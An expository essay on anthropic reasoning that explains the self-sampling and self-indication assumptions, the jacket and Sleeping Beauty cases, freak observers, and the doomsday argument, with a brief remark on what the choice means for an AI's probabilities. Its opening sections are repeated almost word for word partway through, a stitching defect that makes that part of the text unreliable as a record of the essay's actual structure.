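# The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, and what they imply for an AI's beliefs

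## Two rules for reasoning from the fact that you exist

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are rival rules for reasoning about probability from the fact that you exist and find yourself in one situation rather than another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined both names in his doctoral dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). The rules support very different beliefs about how large the universe is, how long humanity will last, and which of many similar beings a given thinker is likely to be.

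The subject is called anthropic reasoning, and it grew out of a familiar worry about biased samples. In Bostrom's example, someone who fishes a lake with a net that lets through everything shorter than 20 centimetres cannot conclude from a catch of long fish that the lake has no short ones. Observations are also filtered, because nobody collects data from a place where nobody exists. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but in a universe with enough planets this is very little evidence of how often it evolves, because any species that raises the question will find that life evolved on its own planet. Bostrom calls this kind of bias an observational selection effect. SSA and SIA are two proposed ways to correct for it.

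### One coin and a million blue jackets

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith describes a case that isolates the disagreement between the two rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, who wears a red jacket. If it lands tails, he creates one person in a red jacket and a million people in blue ones. Everyone wakes up alone in a room and knows all of this. You wake up in the dark and cannot see your jacket. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Then the light comes on and you see that your jacket is red. How confident should you be now?

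Both questions ask for a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to revise a credence is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. When there are only two hypotheses, it is easier to work with odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

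A bystander can easily use the rule here. Suppose a visitor who knows the set-up picks one of the occupied rooms at random and finds someone in a red jacket. This was certain on heads but had only one chance in 1,000,001 on tails, so the visitor's odds move from 1:1 to 1,000,001:1 in favour of heads. Suppose instead that the visitor learns only that someone, in some room, is wearing red. That was certain either way, so the odds stay at 1:1.

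The person inside the room is harder to advise. If you are that person, you have learned "I am wearing red", which is stronger than "somebody is wearing red", yet nobody picked you from a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* calls a belief like this self-locating because it is about your own position in the world, and contrasts it with beliefs about how the world is in itself. "The coin landed tails" is a belief of the second kind, while "I am the one in red" is self-locating, and you could not work it out from even a complete list of who wears what in which room.

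One might think that a fair coin calls for a credence of 1/2 before the light comes on and 1/2 afterwards, and that no special rule is needed. Bostrom closes off this way out in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. The argument there concerns men with black and white beards, but it carries over directly. A blue jacket would prove tails. So, in the dark, you know that one of the two things you might discover would take your credence in heads to zero, and it follows that the other discovery must push it up. To put it in symbols,

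P(heads) = P(heads | red) × P(red) + P(heads | blue) × P(blue),

and the last term is zero. If P(heads) and P(heads | red) are both 1/2, then P(red) must be 1. You would have to be certain, while still in the dark, that your jacket is red, although you think it quite possible that a million people are sitting in the dark in blue ones.

A red jacket is evidence for heads, and its strength depends on how likely you were to be the one in red if the coin landed tails. The obvious answer is one chance in 1,000,001. Bostrom defends answers of this type with a simpler case. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, 90 of which are blue on the outside and 10 red. Most people say each prisoner should have a credence of 0.9 that his cell is blue, and a betting argument supports them. The prisoners all have the same evidence, so presumably they should all have the same credence, and 0.9 is the only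 value at which nobody can offer them bets that guarantee them a collective loss. It would still be the right number if they had occupied their cells since the beginning of the universe, without any lottery having assigned them, because the prisoners' uncertainty about which cell they are in does not depend on any physical randomness.

Supporters of SSA and SIA both accept this even split. Carlsmith includes it in both rules as a principle of indifference, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, under which you divide your credence within a single possible world equally among the positions your evidence leaves open. The two sides disagree about how to divide credence between worlds that contain different numbers of people.

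### Freak observers

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argued that ordinary science needs a rule of this kind, just as the jacket and prison puzzles do, and that scientists have been relying on one without noticing.

The argument starts from cosmological theories that Bostrom had in view, on which space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes. Black holes evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, a random process with a tiny but non-zero chance of producing any physical object, including a human brain in any state. With infinitely many black holes, even objects this improbable will appear. Somewhere a brain has just formed with the vivid experience of reading one temperature off a radio telescope, and somewhere else a brain has formed with the experience of reading a different one. Random collisions in a cloud of gas could also produce such brains, which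 physicists call "Boltzmann brains". So in a big enough and random enough world, somebody makes every observation that a human being could make.

Now take two theories about the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. According to T1 its temperature is about 2.7 kelvin, which is the value that astronomers measure. According to T2 it is 3.1. Both theories are consistent with B, the proposition that the world is big in the sense just described. Let E be the evidence that someone observes a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. By Bayes' rule,

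P(T1 | E & B) = P(E | T1 & B) × P(T1 | B) / P(E | B).

In a big world, someone is practically certain to make the observation whichever theory is true. P(E | T1 & B) and P(E | B) are therefore both about 1, so they cancel, and the measurement doesn't change credence in T1 or, by the same reasoning, in T2. Decades of radio astronomy would have given nobody any reason to prefer 2.7 to 3.1. The derivation doesn't require T1 to be a theory about the cosmos, so the same problem arises for every other empirical question.

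This problem is worse than the old sceptical worry that one might be dreaming or deceived. That worry concerns a mere possibility, whereas a big world really does contain observers with every possible misleading experience. Counting only accurate observations as evidence does not solve the problem. If random processes can assemble a brain, they can also assemble a brain with a working instrument and a small patch of surroundings at 2.7 kelvin, so even if T2 is true, someone accurately observes that temperature. Bostrom allows that the largest structures, such as superclusters of galaxies, may be too big to arise in this way, but that would save only the evidence about those structures and leave the problem unsolved for the rest of science.

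Bostrom takes the conclusion to be absurd and traces the error to how the argument describes the evidence. Astronomers know that they themselves observe 2.7 kelvin, not just that someone does. A big world guarantees that someone will make that observation, but not that you will, so the likelihoods need no longer be 1. Assigning them values requires a rule that links how many observers see what to the probability that you see it. Bostrom uses SSA, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. If T1 is true, almost everyone who takes the measurement competently gets 2.7. If T2 is true, only people who are deluded or very unusually placed get 2.7. Your own reading of 2.7 is therefore far more probable on T1, which makes it evidence for T1 over T2.

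As an argument that some rule for self-locating evidence is needed, this seems to me hard to resist.

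## Two rules for reasoning from the fact that you exist

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are rival rules of probabilistic reasoning. Both treat as evidence the fact that you exist and find yourself in one situation rather than another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both in his doctoral dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). The two rules support very different beliefs about how large the universe is, how long humanity will last, and which of many similar beings you are likely to be.

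This subject is called anthropic reasoning, and it grew out of a familiar worry about biased samples. In an example from Bostrom, someone who fishes a lake with a net that lets through everything shorter than 20 centimetres cannot conclude from a catch of long fish that the lake has no short ones. Observations are filtered too, because they can only come from places where observers exist. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but if the universe has enough planets, we can infer very little from this about how often it evolves, because any species that asks the question will find that life evolved on its own planet. Bostrom calls this kind of bias an observational selection effect. SSA and SIA are two accounts of how to correct for it.

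### One coin and a million blue jackets

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) describes a case that isolates the disagreement. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, who wears a red jacket. If it lands tails, he creates one person in a red jacket and a million people in blue ones. Everyone wakes up alone in a room and knows all of this. You wake up in the dark and cannot see your jacket. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Then the light comes on and you see that your jacket is red. How confident should you be now?

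Both questions ask for a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to revise a credence is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. When there are only two hypotheses, it is easier to work with odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

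A bystander can easily apply the rule here. Suppose a visitor who knows the set-up opens one of the occupied rooms at random and sees a red jacket. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only one chance in 1,000,001 if it landed tails, so the visitor's odds move from 1:1 to 1,000,001:1 in favour of heads. If the visitor instead learns only that somebody in one of the rooms is wearing red, the odds stay at 1:1, because that was certain either way.

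The person inside the room is harder to advise. If you are that person, you have learned "I am wearing red", which is stronger than "somebody is wearing red", but nobody picked you out of a group. Your new belief is self-locating, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines as being about one's own position in the world, in contrast to beliefs about how the world is in itself. "The coin landed tails" is about the world, while "I am the one in red" is about where in the world you are, and a complete list of who wears what in which room would not tell you whether it is true.

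One might think that a fair coin calls for a credence of 1/2 before the light comes on and 1/2 afterwards, and that there is nothing more to discuss. Bostrom closes off this way out in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. The argument there concerns men with black and white beards, but it carries over directly. A blue jacket would prove tails. So, in the dark, you know that one of the two things you might discover would take your credence in heads to zero, and it follows that the other discovery must push it up. In symbols,

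P(heads) = P(heads | red) × P(red) + P(heads | blue) × P(blue),

and the last term is zero. If P(heads) and P(heads | red) are both 1/2, then P(red) must be 1. You would have to be certain, while still in the dark, that your jacket is red, although you think it quite possible that a million people are sitting in the dark in blue ones.

So a red jacket is evidence for heads, and its strength depends on how likely you were to be the one in red if the coin landed tails. The obvious answer is one chance in 1,000,001. Bostrom defends answers of this type with a simpler case. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, 90 of which are blue on the outside and 10 red. Most people say each prisoner should have a credence of 0.9 in being in a blue cell, and a betting argument supports this. The prisoners all have the same evidence, so presumably they should all have the same credence, and 0.9 is the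 only value at which nobody can offer them bets that guarantee them a collective loss. Even if they had been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, without any lottery, 0.9 would still be right, because their uncertainty comes from what they don't know and does not depend on physical randomness.

Both sides in the dispute between SSA and SIA can accept this even split. Carlsmith writes it into both rules as a principle of indifference, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga: within a single possible world, you assign equal credence to every position your evidence leaves open. The two sides disagree about how to divide credence between worlds with different numbers of people.

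### Freak observers

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that ordinary science needs a rule of this kind, just as the jacket and prison puzzles do.

The argument begins with the size of the universe. On the cosmological theories Bostrom had in view, space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes. Black holes evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, a random process with a tiny but non-zero chance of producing any physical object, including a human brain in any state. With infinitely many black holes, even such improbable objects appear somewhere. Somewhere a brain has just popped into existence with the experience of reading one temperature off a radio telescope, and somewhere else there is a brain with the experience of reading a different one. Random collisions in a cloud of gas could also produce such brains, which physicists call "Boltzmann brains".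 So in a big enough and random enough world, somebody makes every observation that a human being could make.

Take two theories about the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the early universe. According to T1 its temperature is about 2.7 kelvin, which is the value that astronomers measure. According to T2 it is 3.1. Both theories are compatible with B, the proposition that the world is big in the sense that matters here. Let E be the evidence that someone observes a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. By Bayes' rule,

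P(T1 | E & B) = P(E | T1 & B) × P(T1 | B) / P(E | B).

In a big world, someone is practically certain to make the observation whichever theory is true. P(E | T1 & B) and P(E | B) are therefore both about 1, so they cancel, and credence in T1 is the same after the measurement as before. The same is true of T2, so decades of radio astronomy would have given nobody any reason to prefer 2.7 to 3.1. The derivation doesn't require T1 to be a theory about the cosmos, so the same problem arises for every other empirical question.

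This problem is worse than the old sceptical worry that one might be dreaming, because a big world actually contains observers with every possible misleading experience, whereas the dream is only a possibility. Counting only accurate observations as evidence does not solve it. If random processes can assemble a brain, they can also assemble a brain together with a working instrument and a small patch of surroundings at 2.7 kelvin, so even if T2 is true, someone accurately observes that temperature. Bostrom allows that the very largest structures, such as superclusters of galaxies, may be too big to arise in this way, but that would save only the evidence about those structures, and the rest of science would still face the problem.

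Bostrom treats the conclusion as a reductio and locates the error in the description of the evidence. Astronomers know that they themselves observe 2.7 kelvin, not just that someone does. A big world guarantees that someone will observe 2.7, but not that you will, so the likelihoods need no longer be 1. Calculating them requires a rule that gets from how many observers see what to the probability that you see it. Bostrom proposes SSA, which says to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Almost everyone who takes the measurement competently gets 2.7 if T1 is true, whereas only people who are deluded or in very unusual places get it if T2 is true. Your own reading of 2.7 is therefore far more probable on T1, so it can again count as evidence for T1 over T2.

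This is a strong argument that science needs some rule for self-locating evidence, but a much weaker one for SSA in particular, and Bostrom himself recommends only SSA "or something like it". SIA can solve the same problem, as another of Carlsmith's cases shows. God tosses a coin and creates ten people however it lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. You see that yours is red. Under SSA you compare the shares of people with red jackets, 1/10 and 10/10, and under SIA you compare their numbers, 1 and 10. Both give a credence of 1/11 in heads. The two rules agree whenever the competing hypotheses imply the same total number of observers, because the shares are then in the same ratio as the head-counts. This is true of the microwave background example if T1 and T2 imply equally many observers. Bostrom also simplifies by assuming that the number of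 observers is finite, though enormous. The cosmology that created the problem is infinite, and in an infinite world neither a share nor a head-count has an obvious meaning.

### The formulas at work

Stating the rules exactly requires two terms. Your epistemic situation is everything you know and experience, so two people in the same epistemic situation could not tell which of them they were. Your reference class is the set of observers from which SSA treats you as randomly drawn. Deciding who belongs in it is notoriously difficult, but in the jacket case it can be everyone in the rooms.

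For a possible world w, let P(w) be the prior credence in w, which rests on ordinary evidence and ignores the question of which observer you are. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w who are in your epistemic situation, and N(w) the number who are in your reference class. Then:

SSA: the posterior credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w) / N(w).

SIA: the posterior credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w).

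Your credence in each world is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and it is split evenly among the n(w) people you might be in that world. SSA therefore favours worlds where a larger share of the reference class is in your situation, while SIA favours worlds where a larger number of people are in it.

In the dark, everyone in the rooms is in your epistemic situation. On heads, n and N are both 1, and on tails they are both 1,000,001. The SSA fraction is 1 either way, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. The SIA weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 1,000,001 for tails, so your credence in heads is 1 in 1,000,002. When the light comes on and you see red, n drops to 1 in both worlds, while N stays the same. The SIA weights are now equal, and the SSA weight for tails has shrunk by a factor of 1,000,001.

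| Credence in heads | In the dark | After seeing a red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 |
| SIA | 1 in 1,000,002 | 1/2 |

Each rule gives an extreme credence where the other gives a moderate one, because the two rules divide credence differently among the positions you might occupy. In the dark, there are 1,000,002 such positions: the lone person on heads and each of the 1,000,001 people on tails. SIA gives them all the same credence. SSA first divides credence equally between the two worlds, so the lone person gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1 in 2,000,002. If you then see that your jacket is red, under either rule you rule out the million blue positions and rescale your credence in the two that remain. SIA then makes heads and tails equally likely, while SSA favors heads by 1,000,001 to 1.

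So the jacket multiplies the odds on heads by 1,000,001 under both rules, and under any other rule that combines Bayes' rule with an even split among the people on tails. These rules can differ only in the odds they start from. A compromise that started at 1,000 to 1 against heads would end at about 1,000 to 1 in favour, which is high confidence both times. Anyone who finds extreme confidence about a fair coin unacceptable both in the dark and in the light must therefore give up either the even split or Bayes' rule.

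The visitor example also shows how SSA and SIA differ. Under SSA, you are in the position of a visitor who chooses at random among the *occupied* rooms. For SIA, imagine that there are 1,000,001 rooms whichever way the coin lands, that all but one are empty on heads, and that the visitor knocks on a door at random. If someone answers, that is strong evidence for tails. If the person who answers is wearing red, heads and tails are equally likely again, because the knock had the same chance of finding the one red jacket in either world. The two assumptions disagree about whether an answered door is a fair model of your existence. Under SIA, you might not have existed even in a world where somebody had exactly your experiences, so your existence is evidence about which world is real. Under SSA, it is not evidence as long as every world you are considering has at least one person in your situation.

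Neither rule has a convincing explanation of what makes it true. For SIA, Carlsmith imagines a God who reaches into a hat of possible people and is more likely to pull you out the more often he reaches in. This fails if the hat contains infinitely many people, since any finite number of draws would give you no appreciable chance of being picked. For SSA, he imagines a God who was going to create you in any case and then made you a random member of the reference class. Bostrom rejects the demand for a mechanism. He treats the probabilities in SSA as epistemic and compares the rule to David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says you should match your credence to an objective chance that you know, unless you have further relevant information. Carlsmith replies that without a mechanism it is unclear why such credences should track the truth, though he admits that the hat story leaves SIA with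 the same problem. He defines the two rules by their arithmetic rather than by these stories.

### An addition to SSA, or an alternative to it

Bostrom originally presented SIA as an extra premise that someone who already accepts SSA might adopt, not as a competitor to SSA. He did this in the dissertation and again in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The book's example is a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. It makes one man with a black beard on tails, and two men on heads, one with a black beard and one with a white. With SSA alone, a man's credence in heads is 1/2 before he sees his beard and falls to 1/3 when he finds that it is black. With SIA added, he treats his existence as twice as likely if the machine made two men, so his credence in heads starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/2 when he sees the black beard.

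Bostrom words SIA as a premise that can be added to SSA. Given that you exist, and other things being equal, you should "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist". This premise multiplies the weight of a world by N, the size of the reference class, and SSA then multiplies it by n/N. The Ns cancel, leaving n, so what Bostrom calls "SSA & SIA" is the same rule that Carlsmith calls plain SIA.

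SIA first drew interest because of this cancellation. Bostrom credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first using something like SIA, in 1992, as an objection to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. He credits Kopf and colleagues with first proving, two years later, that the cancellation is exact. Bostrom was not persuaded, and argued in his dissertation that you should regard yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, not from all possible ones, because only actual observers ever regard themselves as samples of anything. A defender of SIA can agree that anyone who asks the question must exist and still deny the conclusion, because it does not follow that *you* would have been among those asking whichever way the coin had landed.

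Carlsmith accepts that the two-step and one-step versions give the same answer in every case, so no example could decide between them. His reasons for preferring the one-step version concern what a reasoner has to accept. The two-step version uses a reference class, even though the choice of class makes no difference to the answer, while the one-step version doesn't need one. The two-step version also makes SIA look like a trick, in which an enormous shift towards populous worlds happens to cancel an enormous shift away from them. If only n matters, there are no such shifts to cancel once you have seen your red jacket. One person is in your situation on heads and one on tails, and the coin was fair, so heads and tails are equally likely.

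Carlsmith also gives a more practical reason in an earlier essay, *Learning from the fact that you exist*. Under SIA, extra observers count in a hypothesis's favour only to the extent that you might be one of them, so the slogan that SIA favours worlds with more observers is misleading. Once you know that your jacket is red, a hypothesis gains nothing by adding a million people in blue, any number of chimpanzees, or civilizations on planets you can tell you are not on. The slogan is accurate for someone who knows only that they are an observer, since that person would have to favour observers in general.

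SIA and SSA can give the same answers as they do for exact copies even if other people don't share your experiences, as long as each person was equally likely to have them. This matters because "in your epistemic situation" is a strict condition. Your situation includes the exact creases on your hands, which a million strangers in dark rooms will not share. Carlsmith illustrates the point with a small calculation. Suppose there is one person on heads and two on tails, and a separate fair coin gives each person one of two complete sets of experiences, A or B. You have A. The remaining possibilities are heads with A, and tails with AA, AB or BA, at prior odds of 2:1:1:1. SIA multiplies each by its number of people with A, which gives 2:2:1:1 and a credence of 1/3 in heads. SSA multiplies each by its share of people with A, which gives 2:1:½:½ and a credence of 1/2. Both credences match those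 for exact copies.

### Moments instead of people

Both rules, as stated, count people, which is a problem when someone is unsure what time it is. The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday before a fair coin toss. On heads, she wakes once, on Monday. On tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the Monday waking. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? Counting people doesn't help her answer, because there is one person however the coin lands.

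Bostrom's remedy, in *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, is to count observer-moments, brief stretches of a single observer's existence, instead of observers. Under this version of SSA, the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if your present moment were a random sample from all the moments in its reference class. In Bostrom's example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room, then one hour in another, and then dies. Throughout the three hours, his credence that he is in the first room should be 2/3. A moment can last five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments are equally long. Carlsmith also states SIA in terms of observer-moments, so doubt about whether it is Monday or Tuesday works the same way as doubt about whether you are Bob or Sam. Sleeping Beauty then has two moments of waking on tails and one on heads. SIA gives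 her a credence of 1/3 in heads, and SSA gives her 1/2 if her reference class consists only of those wakings.

The change to observer-moments also gave Bostrom a new way to handle the coin-toss cases. He suggested that moments in the dark and moments in the light could belong to different reference classes, because the people in them have different information. A man who has just found that his beard is black would then be alone in his class whether the coin landed heads or tails, and his credence in heads would be 1/2, as it was in the dark. Bostrom had called this pair of answers incoherent in an earlier chapter, but he now holds that the two moments may legitimately weigh their evidence differently. Carlsmith counts it as a defect that the man learns nothing about the coin from his beard. The objection has some force, because a white beard would have settled how the coin landed.

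Bostrom adds that equal stretches of *subjective* time may be the right unit. If two similar minds ran on separate computers, the one on the computer with the faster clock would have more observer-moments per second and so would count for more. His arguments don't depend on this, but it shows how soon applying the rules requires answers to questions that humans can usually ignore.

An AI that ranks its options by expected value would find it harder than a person to ignore the choice between SSA and SIA, because it needs a probability for every hypothesis it considers. When those hypotheses differ over how many observers share its evidence, the probabilities depend on whether it follows SSA, SIA or some third rule. In the jacket case, the choice changes the odds by a factor of about a million, which is more than most ordinary evidence could undo. Such cases are also less contrived for software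 than for people, since an operator can start the same program any number of times from the same state.

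## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies SSA to a version of the jacket case drawn from human history. Your birth rank, meaning your position in the order of all human births, replaces the red jacket, and the question of how many humans there will ever be replaces the coin. Roughly 60 billion people have been born so far, so your rank is somewhere near 60 billion. The argument's conclusion is that humanity will probably die out sooner than the known dangers alone would suggest.

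According to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler and published the first clear statement in 1989. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen also seems to have had the idea, perhaps under Tipler's influence. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently found a version and published it in 1993. Gott's calculation differs from Carter and Leslie's and has faults that theirs lacks.

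### Ball number seven

You have two urns that look the same. One contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. The chance of that was one in ten with the ten-ball urn and one in a million with the million-ball urn. Your odds therefore move from 1:1 to 100,000:1 in favour of the ten-ball urn, a credence of 99.999%.

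Carter and Leslie's argument puts people in the place of balls. It has four premises:

1. Ordinary evidence about wars, diseases, asteroids and other dangers gives you a prior credence in each hypothesis about N, the number of humans who will ever live.
2. You should reason as if you were a random sample from those N humans. For any birth rank up to N, the probability that it is yours is therefore 1/N.
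3. Your birth rank is about 60 billion.
4. You should revise your credences by Bayes' rule.

It follows that smaller totals gain credence at the expense of larger ones, provided they are at least 60 billion. To see by how much, suppose that there are only two possibilities, a total of 200 billion humans and a total of 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a credence of 10%. The prior odds are 1:9. Your birth rank had a probability of 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger, a ratio of 1,000, so

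posterior odds = 1/9 × 1,000 = 1,000/9.

Your credence in the smaller total should now be 1,000/1,009, or about 99%.

The resulting probability of early extinction depends heavily on the prior. Bostrom's prior of 5% rises to about 98%, while a prior of one in a thousand rises to about 50% and one in a million to about 0.1%. Leslie therefore presents the conclusion as a shift in credence, not a forecast. He also hopes that people who accept it will work harder to reduce the dangers, which would lower the prior.

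A total of 200 billion need not mean early extinction either. If the population settles at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 150 million births a year, and the remaining 140 billion births will take a little over 900 years. With a much smaller population, they could take far longer. Non-human descendants might also replace humanity, in which case the conclusion depends on whether they count.

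Most of the controversy is about premise 2. Nobody drew you from an urn, so a critic can accept Bayes' rule and still refuse to put the probability of your birth rank at 1/N. Bostrom imagines a Mr Simpson who refuses to reason this way even about urns. He sees that his ball is number 7 and still says it is equally likely to have come from the urn with ten balls or the urn with a million. If, before he looked, he would have put the probability of drawing number 7 at one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one, he needs a reason to have changed his mind, and seeing the number is not such a reason.

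To make the same argument about birth ranks, one must describe a situation in which you know what you now know about the dangers facing humanity but don't know your birth rank. The jacket case contains such a situation, because you spend some time in the dark, but it is hard to find one in human history. Bostrom considers a story in which scientists first tell you that humans are one of a million similar species. You no longer know your birth rank among all observers, so you apply SSA. Then the scientists discover that humans are alone, which puts your rank at 60 billion, and the doomsday calculation seems to follow. But you knew throughout that you were about the 60 billionth *human*, so you could have spread your credence evenly over the million species without spreading it evenly over the positions within a species. Bostrom offers no better story, and he concedes that people who don't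 already find premise 2 intuitive can continue to reject it.

### Gott's interval

Gott did not weigh up any dangers. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that you are a random intelligent observer. If nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it after the first 2.5% of its existence and before the last 2.5%. A thing that is 2.5% of the way through has 39 times its present age still to go, and a thing that is 97.5% of the way through has 1/39 of its present age to go. With 95% confidence, then,

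past/39 < future < 39 × past.

For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom points out that it is better to count births than years, because the population has grown and a random human is more likely to live in a crowded century. With 60 billion births so far, the interval is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births.

The rule has had some successes. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. At 50% confidence, the rule multiplies an object's age by 1/3 and 3, so it predicted that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later. In a later defence of the rule, *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55% for the 95% interval when applied to the 313 world leaders in power on one day in May 1993.

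But Gott's interval cannot be right in general, because it ignores everything else you know. Stonehenge was about 3,870 years old in 1969, so Gott would have given it at least another 99 years with 97.5% confidence. In Bostrom's example, you belong to a terrorist group that is going to blow it up tonight, so you should not share that confidence. Although 95% of random observations fall in the middle 95% of a thing's existence, once you learn how old the thing is, you can give the interval a credence of 95% only if your prior has a suitable shape.

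Gott later supplied a prior in which the probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N, so that every tenfold range of totals is equally likely. Benétreau-Dupin (2014) sets out the calculation in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*. If your birth rank is r, multiplying this prior by the likelihood of 1/N gives a posterior density of r/N² for totals above r. The probability that N exceeds some number x is then r/x, which is 5% for 20r and 2.5% for 40r, Gott's upper limit. Gott's version thus amounts to the Carter–Leslie calculation with a specific prior, whereas Carter and Leslie leave the prior open. Under their calculation, someone who began with a credence of one in a million that the total is 200 billion rather than 200 trillion would still be 99.9% confident of 200 trillion, while Gott's interval allows only a 2.5% chance of any total above 2.4 trillion.

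The 1/N prior is strange for most purposes. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, notes that its probabilities do not add up to 1 unless N is limited, and that Gott suggested an upper limit of 10 to the power 5,000,000 years. On the day the Berlin Wall went up, a prior this wide would have given it about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years, which nobody believed.

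Gott also overlooked a selection effect. You are more likely to come across things that last longer, and this exactly cancels the factor of 1/N in the likelihood. Olum tested both points on Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Their running times do not follow Gott's prior, but among longer runs the number of shows falls off roughly as the inverse square of the running time. For these shows Gott's two mistakes nearly offset each other, which explains some of his good predictions. They don't offset each other for a show that has been open for four days. Gott's rule gives it a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the true figure is 78%. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) likewise grants that the rule has "a grain of truth" but denies that it works universally.

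*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) shows that the apparent oddity of living near the very beginning of history does not support the doomsday conclusion. If your position in history is random, you are also unlikely to be very near the middle. Given 109 billion births so far, we can be 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. This prediction is as valid as Gott's, although it allows for trillions of future people. The Carter–Leslie argument avoids this objection because it does not depend on any position being special. It lowers credence in large totals because they make every particular birth rank less probable, whether early, late or in the middle.

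### How SIA restores the prior

SIA removes the shift. You again start with a credence of 10% in the total of 200 billion. Under SIA, the fact that you exist favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, since there are 1,000 times as many people you might be. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, as in Carter and Leslie's calculation, so your credence returns to 10%.

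| | Odds of 200 billion to 200 trillion | Credence in 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 1:9 | 10% |
| After "I exist" | 1:9,000 | about 0.01% |
| After "my birth rank is 60 billion" | 1:9 | 10% |

The same cancellation occurs for any two totals at least as large as your birth rank. In the one-step version of SIA, the ordinary odds don't change, because each history contains one person with your birth rank.

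Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, present the reply as a partial acceptance of the doomsday argument. They agree that, given that we exist, our existing *now* favours an earlier end, but add that our existing at all favours a later one. Olum defends the same reply with two thought experiments. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people into numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If she chose her subjects at random from a large pool, you were 100 times more likely to be chosen on tails. This offsets the evidence of your low room number, so your credence in heads should be 1/2. If she had promised you a place however the coin landed, taking part is no evidence about the coin, and the low number should raise your credence in heads to 0.99.

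The doomsday argument works if being born is like having such a promise. Olum objects that the experimenter could not have made the promise to everybody. Only ten people get in on heads, so at most ten can have been promised a place. On tails, most of the thousand people must then have got in without a promise, although their situation seems to them just like yours. This is a good objection to the promise as a model of birth, but the random pool is not a perfect model either, because someone left in the pool can find out that they weren't chosen, whereas nobody can find out that they don't exist.

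Dieks, who first raised this kind of objection, now thinks it does not need SIA. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), he argues that our ordinary probabilities already reflect our place in history. People who give humanity a 10% chance of a long future know what century it is. If they forgot the date, they would have to allow that the dangerous period might already be behind them. That is possible only if humanity survives it, so their credence in a long future should rise. Relearning the date would bring it back to 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, Dieks called the doomsday argument formally valid but ineffective, because it relates a prior to a posterior without fixing the value of either.

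The weak point in premise 1 is that the calculation requires the credence you would have if you did not know your birth rank, but the 10% figure comes from people who do know theirs. A supporter of the argument can answer that these people have never considered what their birth rank implies under SSA. That answer assumes that someone who had lost track of the date would still have a credence of 10%. Dieks compares the dispute to the Sleeping Beauty problem and holds that people who answer 1/3 there should find the doomsday argument ineffective, while people who answer 1/2 should accept it.

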